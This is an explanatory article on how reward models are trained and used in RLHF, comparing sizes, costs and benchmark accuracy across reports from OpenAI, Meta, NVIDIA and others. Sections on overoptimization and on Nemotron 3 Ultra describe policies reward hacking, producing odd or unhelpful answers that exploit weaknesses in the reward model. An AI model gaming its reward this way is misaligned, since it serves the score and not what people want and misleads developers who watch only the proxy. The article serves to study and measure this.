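# Reward models in RLHF as policies grow: accuracy, cost and alternatives

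## How a reward model is trained and used in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. People are too slow and expensive to read every answer produced during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

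Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) places it between supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which a program computes. The method depends on the reward model scoring anything the policy writes sensibly, even as policies get larger and better.

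### Collecting comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, is a standard reference for the procedure. About 40 contractors did the labeling. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were examples of good answers written by labelers, covering about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model could follow instructions tolerably well.

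For a further set of about 33,000 prompts, the labelers each ranked between four and nine model-generated answers per prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Feedback can also take other forms, such as scores on a five-point scale, but Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, note that different people may give similar answers inconsistent scores. Choosing between two answers doesn't require a common scale.

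Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from supervised models, and some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

### Training the reward model

Most reward models begin as language models. Developers replace the output layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that returns a single number. The resulting scalar reward model takes the prompt and a complete answer together as input, and the new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token.

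The training data hold choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair it minimizes the loss

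loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores the answer the labeler chose at 2.0 and the other at 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores are reversed, that probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is also larger in the reversed case, because its magnitude is one minus the probability of the labeler's choice (0.73 when reversed, 0.27 originally). Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore change it little.

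The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Because the answers share a prompt, the loss also does not directly determine how the score of a good poem should compare with the score of a good proof. Once trained, however, the reward model scores answers one at a time, and the policy is trained as if those scores measured quality.

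A developer can use a different loss when answers are either right or wrong. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) train one reward model jointly on preference pairs, using the loss above, and on solutions to mathematics and programming problems labelled correct or incorrect.

The most common test of a trained reward model is pairwise accuracy, the percentage of answer pairs outside the training data for which the model gives the higher score to the answer that the label favors. Random guessing would score about 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. It is also only as reliable as the labels, which reflect the opinions of people who sometimes disagree.

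A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output and gives its verdict as text. Lambert reproduces a typical prompt, in which the model receives a question and two answers and must write a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Some generative reward models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and others give only the verdict. A scalar reward model needs a single pass over the answer, whereas a generative one produces its verdict token by token, and a judge that reasons at length can use many times more compute per answer.

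### Training the policy against it

Once the reward model is trained, the last stage needs prompts but no more labels. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated policy for many thousands of prompts.

Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as, sometimes into nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. In the usual form the policy maximizes

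reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is a frozen copy of the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the computation is simple: take an answer the policy has just written, and subtract the log of its probability under the reference from the log of its probability under the policy. If the policy now gives an answer 148 times the probability it had at the start, the difference is 5. With β at 0.1, the penalty turns a score of 2.0 into 1.5.

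Lambert derives the exact policy that would maximize this objective. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Small errors in the reward can therefore have large effects. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, the odds of that answer against any correctly scored one are 148 times too high. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

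The best-known algorithm for updating the policy is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It limits how much any one update can change the policy, separately from the penalty for moving away from the reference. PPO also needs a fourth model, called the value model or critic, because the reward model gives only one score for a whole answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long, and PPO can't tell from that score alone which tokens earned it. The value model estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes a token more likely if the result after it was better than estimated, and less likely if it was worse.

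| Model | Its job in PPO | Where it usually starts | Do its weights change during this stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | The supervised model | Yes |
| Reference | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | A copy of the same supervised model | No |
| Reward model | Scores each complete answer | A language model, trained on comparisons | No |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | The reward model, or a pretrained language model | Yes |

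All four models have the architecture of a language model, and the hardware has to run all of them. The procedure doesn't require the reward model to be as large as the policy. But Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value model from the reward model, and developers who do this with a larger reward model also have a larger value model to train alongside the policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves memory by removing the value model. It still depends just as much on the reward model, which scores several answers that the policy generates for the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group that averages 2, an answer scoring 3 becomes more likely and an answer scoring 1 becomes less likely.

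### Measuring what optimization does

A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method is easy to set up, so researchers often use it to test a reward model. If the selected answers are no better than answers picked at random, the scores carry no useful information about that policy's answers.

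Researchers track how far optimization has gone by the KL distance, which is the divergence used in the penalty, averaged over many answers. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At a distance of 2.3 nats, the trained policy typically gives its own answers about ten times the probability that the starting policy gave them. (Lambert points out that "distance" is a loose word here, because the divergence lacks some properties of a true distance.) For best-of-N, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the distance with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 nats for choosing the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

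RLHF trains a policy to raise a score called the proxy reward, which only approximates what people want. Checking whether real quality rises with it requires a second, more trustworthy judge, and paying people to read answers at every stage of a run is expensive. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model instead of people. They train smaller reward models on pairs it has labeled, and treat its score, called the gold reward, as the true measure of quality within the experiment.

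Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where increases in the proxy reward also bring increases in the gold reward. Suppose that during a run the proxy reward goes from 1 to 2 to 3, while the gold reward goes from 1 to 1.5 and then falls to 1.2. Any training after the gold reward's peak is overoptimization, and a developer who watches only the proxy would not notice it. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get higher scores, even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what people wanted. Typical symptoms are long, confident, unhelpful answers or odd repeated tokens that happen to raise the score.

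### How a reward model can fall behind

A reward model must keep up with its policy, and it can fail to do so in at least three ways, which call for different remedies.

A reward model can score answers wrongly because it lacks ability. To score two proofs correctly, it has to detect the faulty step in one of them, and a small network may be unable to do so however many comparisons it has trained on. An early policy makes obvious errors, but as policies improve, the difference between a good answer and a bad one may be a subtle bug or a source that does not quite support the claim. The natural remedy is to use a more capable reward model, perhaps one that reasons before scoring. That model also needs labels from people or programs able to spot the difference, since a larger network trained on mistaken labels will reproduce the mistakes.

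Another problem is outdated training answers. The reward model is trained on answers from the supervised model, but the policy soon writes different kinds of answers, and the reward model's scores for these may be badly wrong. This is called distribution shift. It can affect a reward model of any size, even if the policy never grows, because training alone changes what the policy writes. The KL penalty is a partial defense. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the penalty keeps the policy close to the training distribution, but it also holds the policy back from better answers that lie further away. A more direct remedy, included in the InstructGPT procedure, is to collect new comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model, and repeat.

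The last reason a reward model may fall behind is cost and instability. A developer may have good reason to think a larger reward model would score better, but be unable to train it reliably or afford to run it on every answer the policy writes. The expense grows if the value model starts from the same network, or if the reward model writes out its reasoning. These practical limits can hold the reward model back even if a good enough one is possible in principle.

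These problems can occur together, and it is seldom clear from a disappointing training run which one caused it. Later sections cover different ones. Developers' reports are the main source on cost and instability. Tests on fixed comparisons mostly measure ability, since their answers stay the same while a real policy changes. Experiments with a simulated judge and training runs at several sizes reflect both ability and outdated answers, while trials that update the reward model during training address outdated answers directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and other methods score answers with written rubrics or programs. For these alternatives, the question is how many of the problems disappear along with the trained reward model and how many recur elsewhere.

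## What developers report about training reward models for large policies

OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and scored all their answers with one 6-billion-parameter reward model. The largest policy was 29 times the size of the reward model. By 2025, NVIDIA was training a policy against a reward model about eight times the policy's size. Developers' technical reports explain some of what changed in between.

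### One small reward model for every policy

Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models with 175 billion parameters. These had the potential to reach a lower validation loss, meaning that they could predict labelers' choices on unseen comparisons more accurately. The team rejected them partly because their training was less stable, which also affected the PPO value model because it starts as a copy of the reward model. Running both networks at 175 billion parameters would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. The 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies.

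If that last finding is right, the lower validation loss produced no visible improvement in the policy, but the evidence is one sentence in an appendix about preliminary experiments. The finished models do show that a small reward model can improve a far larger policy. Labelers preferred the answers of the 175B InstructGPT to those of the original 175B GPT-3 about 85% of the time, though part of that margin came from supervised training on demonstrations. How much more a larger reward model would have improved the same policy is unknown. OpenAI also kept the reward model fixed because this made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

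Overfitting was another problem. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to the reward model, but training for more than one epoch, or full pass through the training data, quickly made its predictions on unseen comparisons worse. Even one epoch could cause overfitting if all the comparisons were shuffled together. When a labeler ranks nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight comparisons, so the network could train on the same answer up to eight times. Ouyang and colleagues instead kept all the comparisons for a prompt in one batch. That stopped the overfitting and saved compute, because nine answers needed nine passes through the network instead of 36. A team in this position needs new comparisons to get a better reward model, because training for longer on the ones it has won't help.

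### Where the memory goes

The figures below are rough calculations, not measurements, of how much of the training memory the reward model used. Ouyang and colleagues stored weights as 16-bit numbers, kept 32-bit master copies of them, and trained with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter. If the gradients take 16 bits and the averages 32 bits each, a trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy and 8 for the averages. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight.

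| Set-up for a 175B policy | Policy, trained | Reference, frozen | Reward model, frozen | Value model, trained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B reward model and value model | 2,800 GB | 350 GB | 350 GB | 2,800 GB | 6.3 TB |
| 6B reward model and value model | 2,800 GB | 350 GB | 12 GB | 96 GB | 3.3 TB |
| 175B reward model, 6B value model | 2,800 GB | 350 GB | 350 GB | 96 GB | 3.6 TB |
| 175B reward model, no value model (GRPO) | 2,800 GB | 350 GB | 350 GB | none | 3.5 TB |

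Moving from the 6B pair to the 175B pair adds about 3 TB, of which the value model accounts for 2.7 TB. Enlarging the reward model alone would add about a tenth to the total. The calculation leaves out the memory used to generate answers and the time spent scoring them, but it suggests that OpenAI's argument about computing requirements was mostly about the value model. A developer who initializes the value model from a network other than the reward model, or who uses an algorithm without a value model, can run a much larger reward model with modest extra memory.

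### Llama 2 and the weekly refresh

Meta trained two scalar reward models for Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, because a single model had trouble with both goals, which sometimes conflict. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model without that knowledge may be unable to tell a correct date from an invented one, and may reward the policy for making things up.

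The argument is plausible, and it counts against very small reward models, which know less, but OpenAI's experience gives it little support. OpenAI started the InstructGPT reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model. These starting points were all the same size, however, so the comparison provides little evidence about reward models that lack knowledge because they are small.

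Meta had far more data than OpenAI, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different variants of the model and marked which was better and by how much. The labels arrived in weekly batches, and the team used them to measure how reward models of several sizes improved as the data grew. With a similar amount of data, larger reward models were more accurate, and accuracy was still rising when the measurements ended.

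Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs. Agreement was 80.7% where annotators had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Some of the low agreement on close pairs comes from the labels, since annotators also agree with each other less on those pairs. It is still a problem for anyone training a strong policy, because the policy's answers may all be fairly good and therefore close in quality.

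Meta inferred that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model would directly improve Llama 2-Chat. Its scaling measurements don't test this, because Meta measured the accuracy of its reward models without training a policy against each one. OpenAI had done that on a small scale, and found no visible gain from a reward model with the potential for lower loss.

The weekly schedule was also meant to guard against distribution shift, which Meta warned could quickly lower the reward model's accuracy. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected fresh comparisons of answers from the latest policy, and it trained five successive RLHF versions this way. The team also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on a mixture of open datasets. If the policies had been exploiting flaws in Meta's own reward models, the two sets of scores should have diverged.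 They did not, and Meta suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. It had no policy trained without updates for comparison, but a later section covers controlled tests that include one.

Up to the fourth version, Meta also avoided the computation a value model requires. It used rejection sampling, which runs best-of-N on the largest policy and then trains that policy on the winning answers as if they were demonstrations. Meta trained the smaller policies on answers selected from the 70B model. It added PPO only at the end, for 200 to 400 iterations. At an average of about 330 seconds per iteration for the 70B model, that works out to between 18 and 37 hours, while the labeling took months. For its next generation, Llama 3, Meta trained the policy with DPO instead of PPO.

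### Reward models larger than the policy

The most detailed recent accounts come from NVIDIA, which publishes the open Nemotron models. Its current models are mixtures of experts, which process each token with only a small part of the network. A model's total size determines how much memory it needs, while its active size, the part used for each token, determines how much computation each token requires.

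For Nemotron 3 Nano, a policy with about 30 billion parameters, NVIDIA built a generative reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The reward model reads a conversation and two possible answers, then reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each. It gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first answer is far better and 6 means the second is.

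NVIDIA also trained this reward model with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. The model loses one point for each point of difference between its scores and ranking and those in the preference data, and ten points for a verdict in the wrong format. For example, if the data score the two answers 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, a verdict of 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2 earns −2, because the first score and the ranking are each off by one. Performance on two public tests and on NVIDIA's own validation set improved steadily during this training, whereas InstructGPT's scalar reward model deteriorated after one pass through its data.

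NVIDIA writes in the report that it prefers a generative reward model to a Bradley-Terry one because the generative model generalizes better to new answers. According to NVIDIA, this lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a policy finds answers that score well without being good. NVIDIA bases these claims on earlier research and doesn't present its own comparison.

NVIDIA started from the same Qwen model again to train the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super, a policy with 120 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two main changes from Nano. NVIDIA added newer human preference data, and it used the reward model throughout reinforcement learning on many tasks instead of only in a separate RLHF stage. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which covers another NVIDIA model, describes nearly the same recipe as Nano's.

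NVIDIA changed the arrangement for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the Qwen model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore trained a new generative reward model from Ultra's supervised checkpoint, with more data.

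This is the clearest statement from a developer that the reward model has to grow with the policy. NVIDIA reports it as an observation and gives no figures for how often the exploitation happened or how much the new reward model reduced it. The reward model and its training data grew together, so either could have caused any gain.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA then trained a smaller policy, a 120-billion-parameter successor to Super, with a variant of the large Ultra reward model and new preference data. The ratios in the table are calculated from total parameter counts.

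| Report | Policy | Reward model | Reward model size relative to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, largest policy | 175B | 6B, scalar | 1/29 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | about 30B | 235B, generative | about 8 times |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120B | 235B, generative | about 2 times |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550B | 550B, generative | equal |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 120B | 550B, generative | about 4.6 times |

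Nano could have a reward model eight times its size because another developer had already released a much larger open model. A developer training the largest model available doesn't have that option, so NVIDIA had to use Ultra itself. Without an advantage in size, the reward model may still have an advantage because it can spend extra computation reasoning about an answer, and judging is often easier than writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for DeepSeek's largest model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and used the policy as its own generative reward model.

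### Paying for a reward model that reasons

GRPO has no value model, which reduced the resources needed to train all these Nemotron policies. At the 2 bytes per frozen parameter used above, the Qwen-based reward model takes 470 GB, and training a 30B policy at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 480 GB. By this calculation, a reward model eight times the size of the policy needs roughly as much memory as training the policy does. The larger demand on resources now comes from generating the reasoning that the reward model writes for every pair of answers.

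The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. Nano generated 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every answer with every other would take 120 verdicts. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next one, which takes 16. With 128 prompts per training step, this reduces the total from 15,360 verdicts to 2,048. Each answer still appears once in first place and once in second, which helps offset any bias the reward model has toward one position. The rewards are somewhat less precise, however, because each averages two verdicts instead of 15.

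For the 3.5 generation, NVIDIA trained the reward model to use fewer tokens in its verdicts so that the policy would train faster. Much of Ultra's RLHF took place in a specialist copy of the model called the chat teacher. The final model then learned from the token probabilities of more than ten such teachers, each strong in a different area. NVIDIA could use the compute-heavy verdicts mainly for conversation and leave tasks such as coding to programs that check the result.

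The way developers update reward models has also changed. Meta had to collect new comparisons and retrain Llama 2's reward models to change what they favored. Ultra's reward model scores answers against written principles supplied with the conversation. After each round of RLHF, NVIDIA tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses and prepared data to address them. NVIDIA could also change the principles for the next round without retraining the reward model.

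That makes the standard easy to change. It helps less with distribution shift, because a reward model given new instructions was still trained to judge older answers. These reports don't show whether a large reasoning reward model needs updating as often as Llama 2's scalar reward models did.

### The case for a small reward model today

Some teams still use small scalar reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026) presents a training recipe built from openly available parts, and its RLHF stage uses a public 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. The team used prompts from the older HH-RLHF dataset, with a penalty on length, after considering HelpSteer3, the preference dataset that NVIDIA also draws on. Although HelpSteer3 had the widest average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers among the datasets they examined, the reward model scored the policy's own answers to its broad and complex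 instructions inconsistently during training.

The small reward model worked, but it restricted what the policy could train on. That may help explain why OpenAI's experience differed from NVIDIA's. InstructGPT's answers were at most about 1,000 tokens long, its training lasted 256,000 episodes (one answer each), and a KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Such a policy may not have changed enough, or faced hard enough tasks, to expose the weaknesses of a 6B reward model. A stronger policy trained on harder instructions is more likely to expose them. This is a guess, since neither company published a comparison that would settle it.

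OpenAI also kept its reward model small because a larger one could be unstable and so make a poor starting point for the value model. That concern still applies to PPO as originally used, but not to methods without a value model. NVIDIA now trains generative reward models, so its reports provide no evidence that a scalar reward model of 175 billion parameters has become easier to train. Cost still matters, but developers now manage it by limiting the number and length of verdicts rather than the size of the network, as OpenAI did.

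### How far to trust production reports

Only developers with very large budgets can train a policy of 550 billion parameters, so their reports may be the first place where a problem specific to that scale appears. The reports are much weaker evidence of what caused a result. For example, Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, while the far larger Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 34.3. These scores don't show that the improved reward model made the difference, because NVIDIA had also changed the preference data and the way it combined the specialist teachers. Super's lead also doesn't extend to IFBench, a public test of instruction following, where Ultra leads by 82.9 to 70.9.

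The recent evidence is also narrow, despite the number of reports. Every reward model in the table that is at least as large as its policy comes from NVIDIA. The reward models for Nano, Super and Cascade 2 share a starting model and much of their preference data, so the three reports amount to evidence about one method. Companies also choose what to publish, and a team that abandoned a huge reward model has little reason to report the attempt.

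The reward model sizes that developers publish don't show which size would have produced the best policy, because compute and availability also influence the choice. OpenAI chose its 6B reward model as a compromise between accuracy, stability and compute, and NVIDIA's use of Qwen depended on a suitable model being free to download. Finding the best size requires runs that vary the reward model's size and hold everything else fixed. One such study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), found that policies kept improving as the reward model grew, even after it became larger than the policy.

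## Reward model accuracy on fixed test comparisons

Tests on fixed comparisons isolate the reward model, which in production tends to change together with the policy, the data and the algorithm. Researchers collect prompts with a better and a worse answer to each, score the same pairs with reward models of several sizes, and compare the models' pairwise accuracy. These tests don't require training a policy, so a team can run them on dozens of reward models with little compute.

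In an early test of this kind, Anthropic trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons (Bai et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Accuracy on new comparisons rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, so going from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy about as much as going from 4 billion to 16 billion. Adding training comparisons had a similar effect.

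*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reported less encouraging results. Increasing the reward model's size from 6B to 32B parameters raised accuracy only slightly, and it stayed at about 65%, close to the 63.2% that Meta reported for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. Either the larger model was hardly better at recognizing quality, or the labels contained little more for it to learn. A single accuracy figure on general preferences can't distinguish between these explanations. Later studies made progress by grouping test pairs by what makes one answer better than the other.

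### WorldPM and its three kinds of test

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested whether reward models follow scaling laws, as language models do when they learn to predict text. This required far more comparisons than anyone can pay labelers to make, so the team used votes from public forums. They took two replies to the same post and treated the one with more net upvotes as the better answer.

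They first trained a 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on StackExchange, a group of moderated question-and-answer sites, scored highest on RewardBench at 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, which suggests that much of what the model learned from the votes wasn't specific to a subject.

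In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, each seen once. They tested the models at intervals on existing benchmarks and recorded the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on the margin between two scores as well as their order.

On adversarial tests, the worse answer looks good but has a planted defect. It may contain a false statement or fluently answer a slightly different question. Loss on these tests fell as a power law at all three model sizes, so each doubling of the training data cut the loss by about the same percentage. Wang and colleagues infer that some well-known weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training data.

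Model size mattered most on the six objective tests, where a program or an answer key determines which answer is correct. These tests covered programming, mathematics, specialist knowledge and following precise instructions. The 1.5B model did not generalize to any of them, regardless of how many forum pairs it was trained on. The 7B model improved slightly on basic programming problems and instruction following, but its loss rose on harder sets, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72B model improved on all six tests.

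Wang and colleagues describe this as emergence, meaning that an ability appears only above some size. The experiment tested only three sizes, with none between 7B and 72B, so it can't show at what size the ability appears or how abruptly. It does support the idea that a small reward model can lack the ability to judge difficult answers, and that more data of the same kind won't give it that ability.

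On the subjective tests, by contrast, loss soon stopped falling or began to rise at every model size, and the 72B model did no better than the 7B one. The labels for these tests came from Chatbot Arena users, who vote between two models' answers on a public website; from trained annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset; and from GPT-4 following written guidelines.

### Does style explain the flat curves?

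Wang and colleagues suggest that users' style preferences hide improvements in the larger reward models. Chatbot Arena users may favor long answers with many headings and bullet points. If a larger reward model gives less weight to length and more to substance, it will disagree with those users more often, and its measured loss will rise even though it judges answers better.

To check this, the team measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then predicted each label from a weighted sum,

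α × (difference in reward scores) + β × (differences in style),

choosing the weights that fit the labels best. If voters like long answers, the style term absorbs that preference, and the reward model no longer loses by ignoring length. For comparison, the team repeated the calculation with β set to zero.

The results supported part of the explanation. Larger models and longer training reduced the correlation between the reward model's choices and answer length. Early in training, the reward model classified 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. As training continued, accuracy stayed about level on the first group and kept rising on the second. With style controlled, the 72B model also beat the 7B model on the Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer2 labels, though it remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

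But more training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Style explains the HelpSteer2 results especially poorly. Controlling for it barely changed them, so a preference for long answers can't be why that curve stayed flat. Overconfidence isn't enough to explain the result either. A reward model that spreads its scores further apart is penalized more for each mistake, but the weight α rescales the scores to fit the labels in both versions of the calculation.

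The curves may also be flat because the training and test preferences came from different groups. WorldPM learned what StackExchange users vote for, while the subjective tests measured what other people, or GPT-4, prefer. Learning more about StackExchange users may not help predict those preferences. If this mismatch is the main reason, the flat curves are weak evidence about a large reward model trained on labels from the people whose preferences it has to predict.

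The same team came closer to that situation when it fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models, without the forum data, on about 800,000 comparisons from the open RLHFlow collection. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the two sizes, with style controlled.

| Test | What decides the better answer | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | Users' preference | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| RMB helpfulness | GPT-4's preference | 78.7% | 79.3% |
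| MMLU-Pro | Correct answer, specialist knowledge | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| GPQA | Correct answer, graduate-level science | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| RM-Bench mathematics | Correct answer | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| RM-Bench code | Correct program | 65.4% | 72.2% |
| OffsetBias | Planted defect | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| RMB harmlessness | GPT-4's preference | 62.9% | 60.5% |

Making the reward model ten times larger raised accuracy by about 11 points on specialist knowledge and on one of the mathematics tests, but by only two points on users' votes. It also lowered accuracy on harmlessness. Gains varied even among questions with correct answers, and on another set of mathematics pairs accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 79.4%. Whether a larger reward model is worth paying for therefore depends on what the policy will be used for. The case is much stronger for difficult questions with correct answers than for general conversation,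 but a program can often check those answers without any reward model.

WorldPM's best-of-N trials suggest that the subjective tests understate the benefit of a larger reward model. The team drew 256 answers to each prompt from a 7B policy and used the 7B and 72B reward models to select among them. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, the 72B model's selections were clearly better, with or without a correction for style. On AlpacaEval, where the uncorrected score mostly follows length, the two models' selections scored similarly until the team applied the correction.

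### How far labelers agree with each other

Even a perfect reward model would not score 100% on human preferences, because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

It is tempting to treat 72.6% as the highest score a reward model could reach, but the real limit depends on how the disagreement is distributed. Suppose that a fraction q of labelers prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two labelers chosen at random agree with probability

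q² + (1 − q)².

A reward model scores highest by always choosing the more popular answer, which matches a randomly chosen labeler with probability q. If q were the same for every pair, agreement of 72.6% between labelers would imply a q of 0.836, so a perfect reward model would score about 84%. If labelers were instead unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, their agreement would still be about 72.6%, but the best possible score would also be about 72.6%, because no reward model can average more than 50% on the evenly split pairs. Real comparisons lie between these extremes.

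The 6B InstructGPT reward model matched the labelers who supplied its training data on 72.4% of comparisons and a separate group of labelers on 69.6%. By this calculation, a larger reward model could have gained at most 11 points on the first group's labels, and perhaps almost nothing. The small improvement in *ChatGLM-RLHF* may also be due to limited room for improvement, but confirming this would require its labelers' agreement rate.

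Asking several people about each pair helps in one of these cases. If q is 0.836 for every pair, the majority of three labelers chooses the more popular answer 93% of the time, and the perfect reward model's score rises from 84% to 93%. If people are evenly split on a pair, the majority label is still random. Llama 2's reward model did worst on close pairs. If such pairs become more common as a policy improves, measured accuracy can fall even though the reward model has not gotten worse.

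### Can better data make up for size?

Unlike the tests described so far, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was designed to separate the best reward models from the merely good ones. It replaced RewardBench, the first widely used public benchmark for reward models, which had become too easy, with leading models scoring above 90%. The new benchmark offers four answers to each prompt, only one of them correct, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from previously unreleased real conversations, which reward models are less likely to have seen in training. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark.

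Five of the six parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on the subject. The sixth, called Ties, asks questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every correct color above every wrong answer and gives the correct ones similar scores. In RLHF, a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would train the policy to favor one correct answer over another for no reason.

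Malik and colleagues also trained many reward models, and found that larger ones scored higher overall. Their best model built on the 8B version of Llama 3.1 averaged 72.8, and the best built on the 70B version averaged 76.1. The larger model gained seven points on factual accuracy, eight on mathematics and twelve on Ties, but lost between one and four points on precise instructions, safety and staying on the subject. On mathematics, the starting model's ability mattered more than its size, since 7B reward models built on Qwen 2.5, a family of language models with strong mathematical skills, beat all the 70B ones.

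A second pass through the training data sometimes helped, contrary to OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT. Eight of the 18 best models in these experiments had trained for two epochs.

The top model in Malik and colleagues' ranking was a small reward model that Skywork AI, a Chinese company, built from Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 84.1, while the best 70B scalar reward model scored 76.5. Large language models acting as judges also scored lower, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. Their developers have since replaced both with stronger models.

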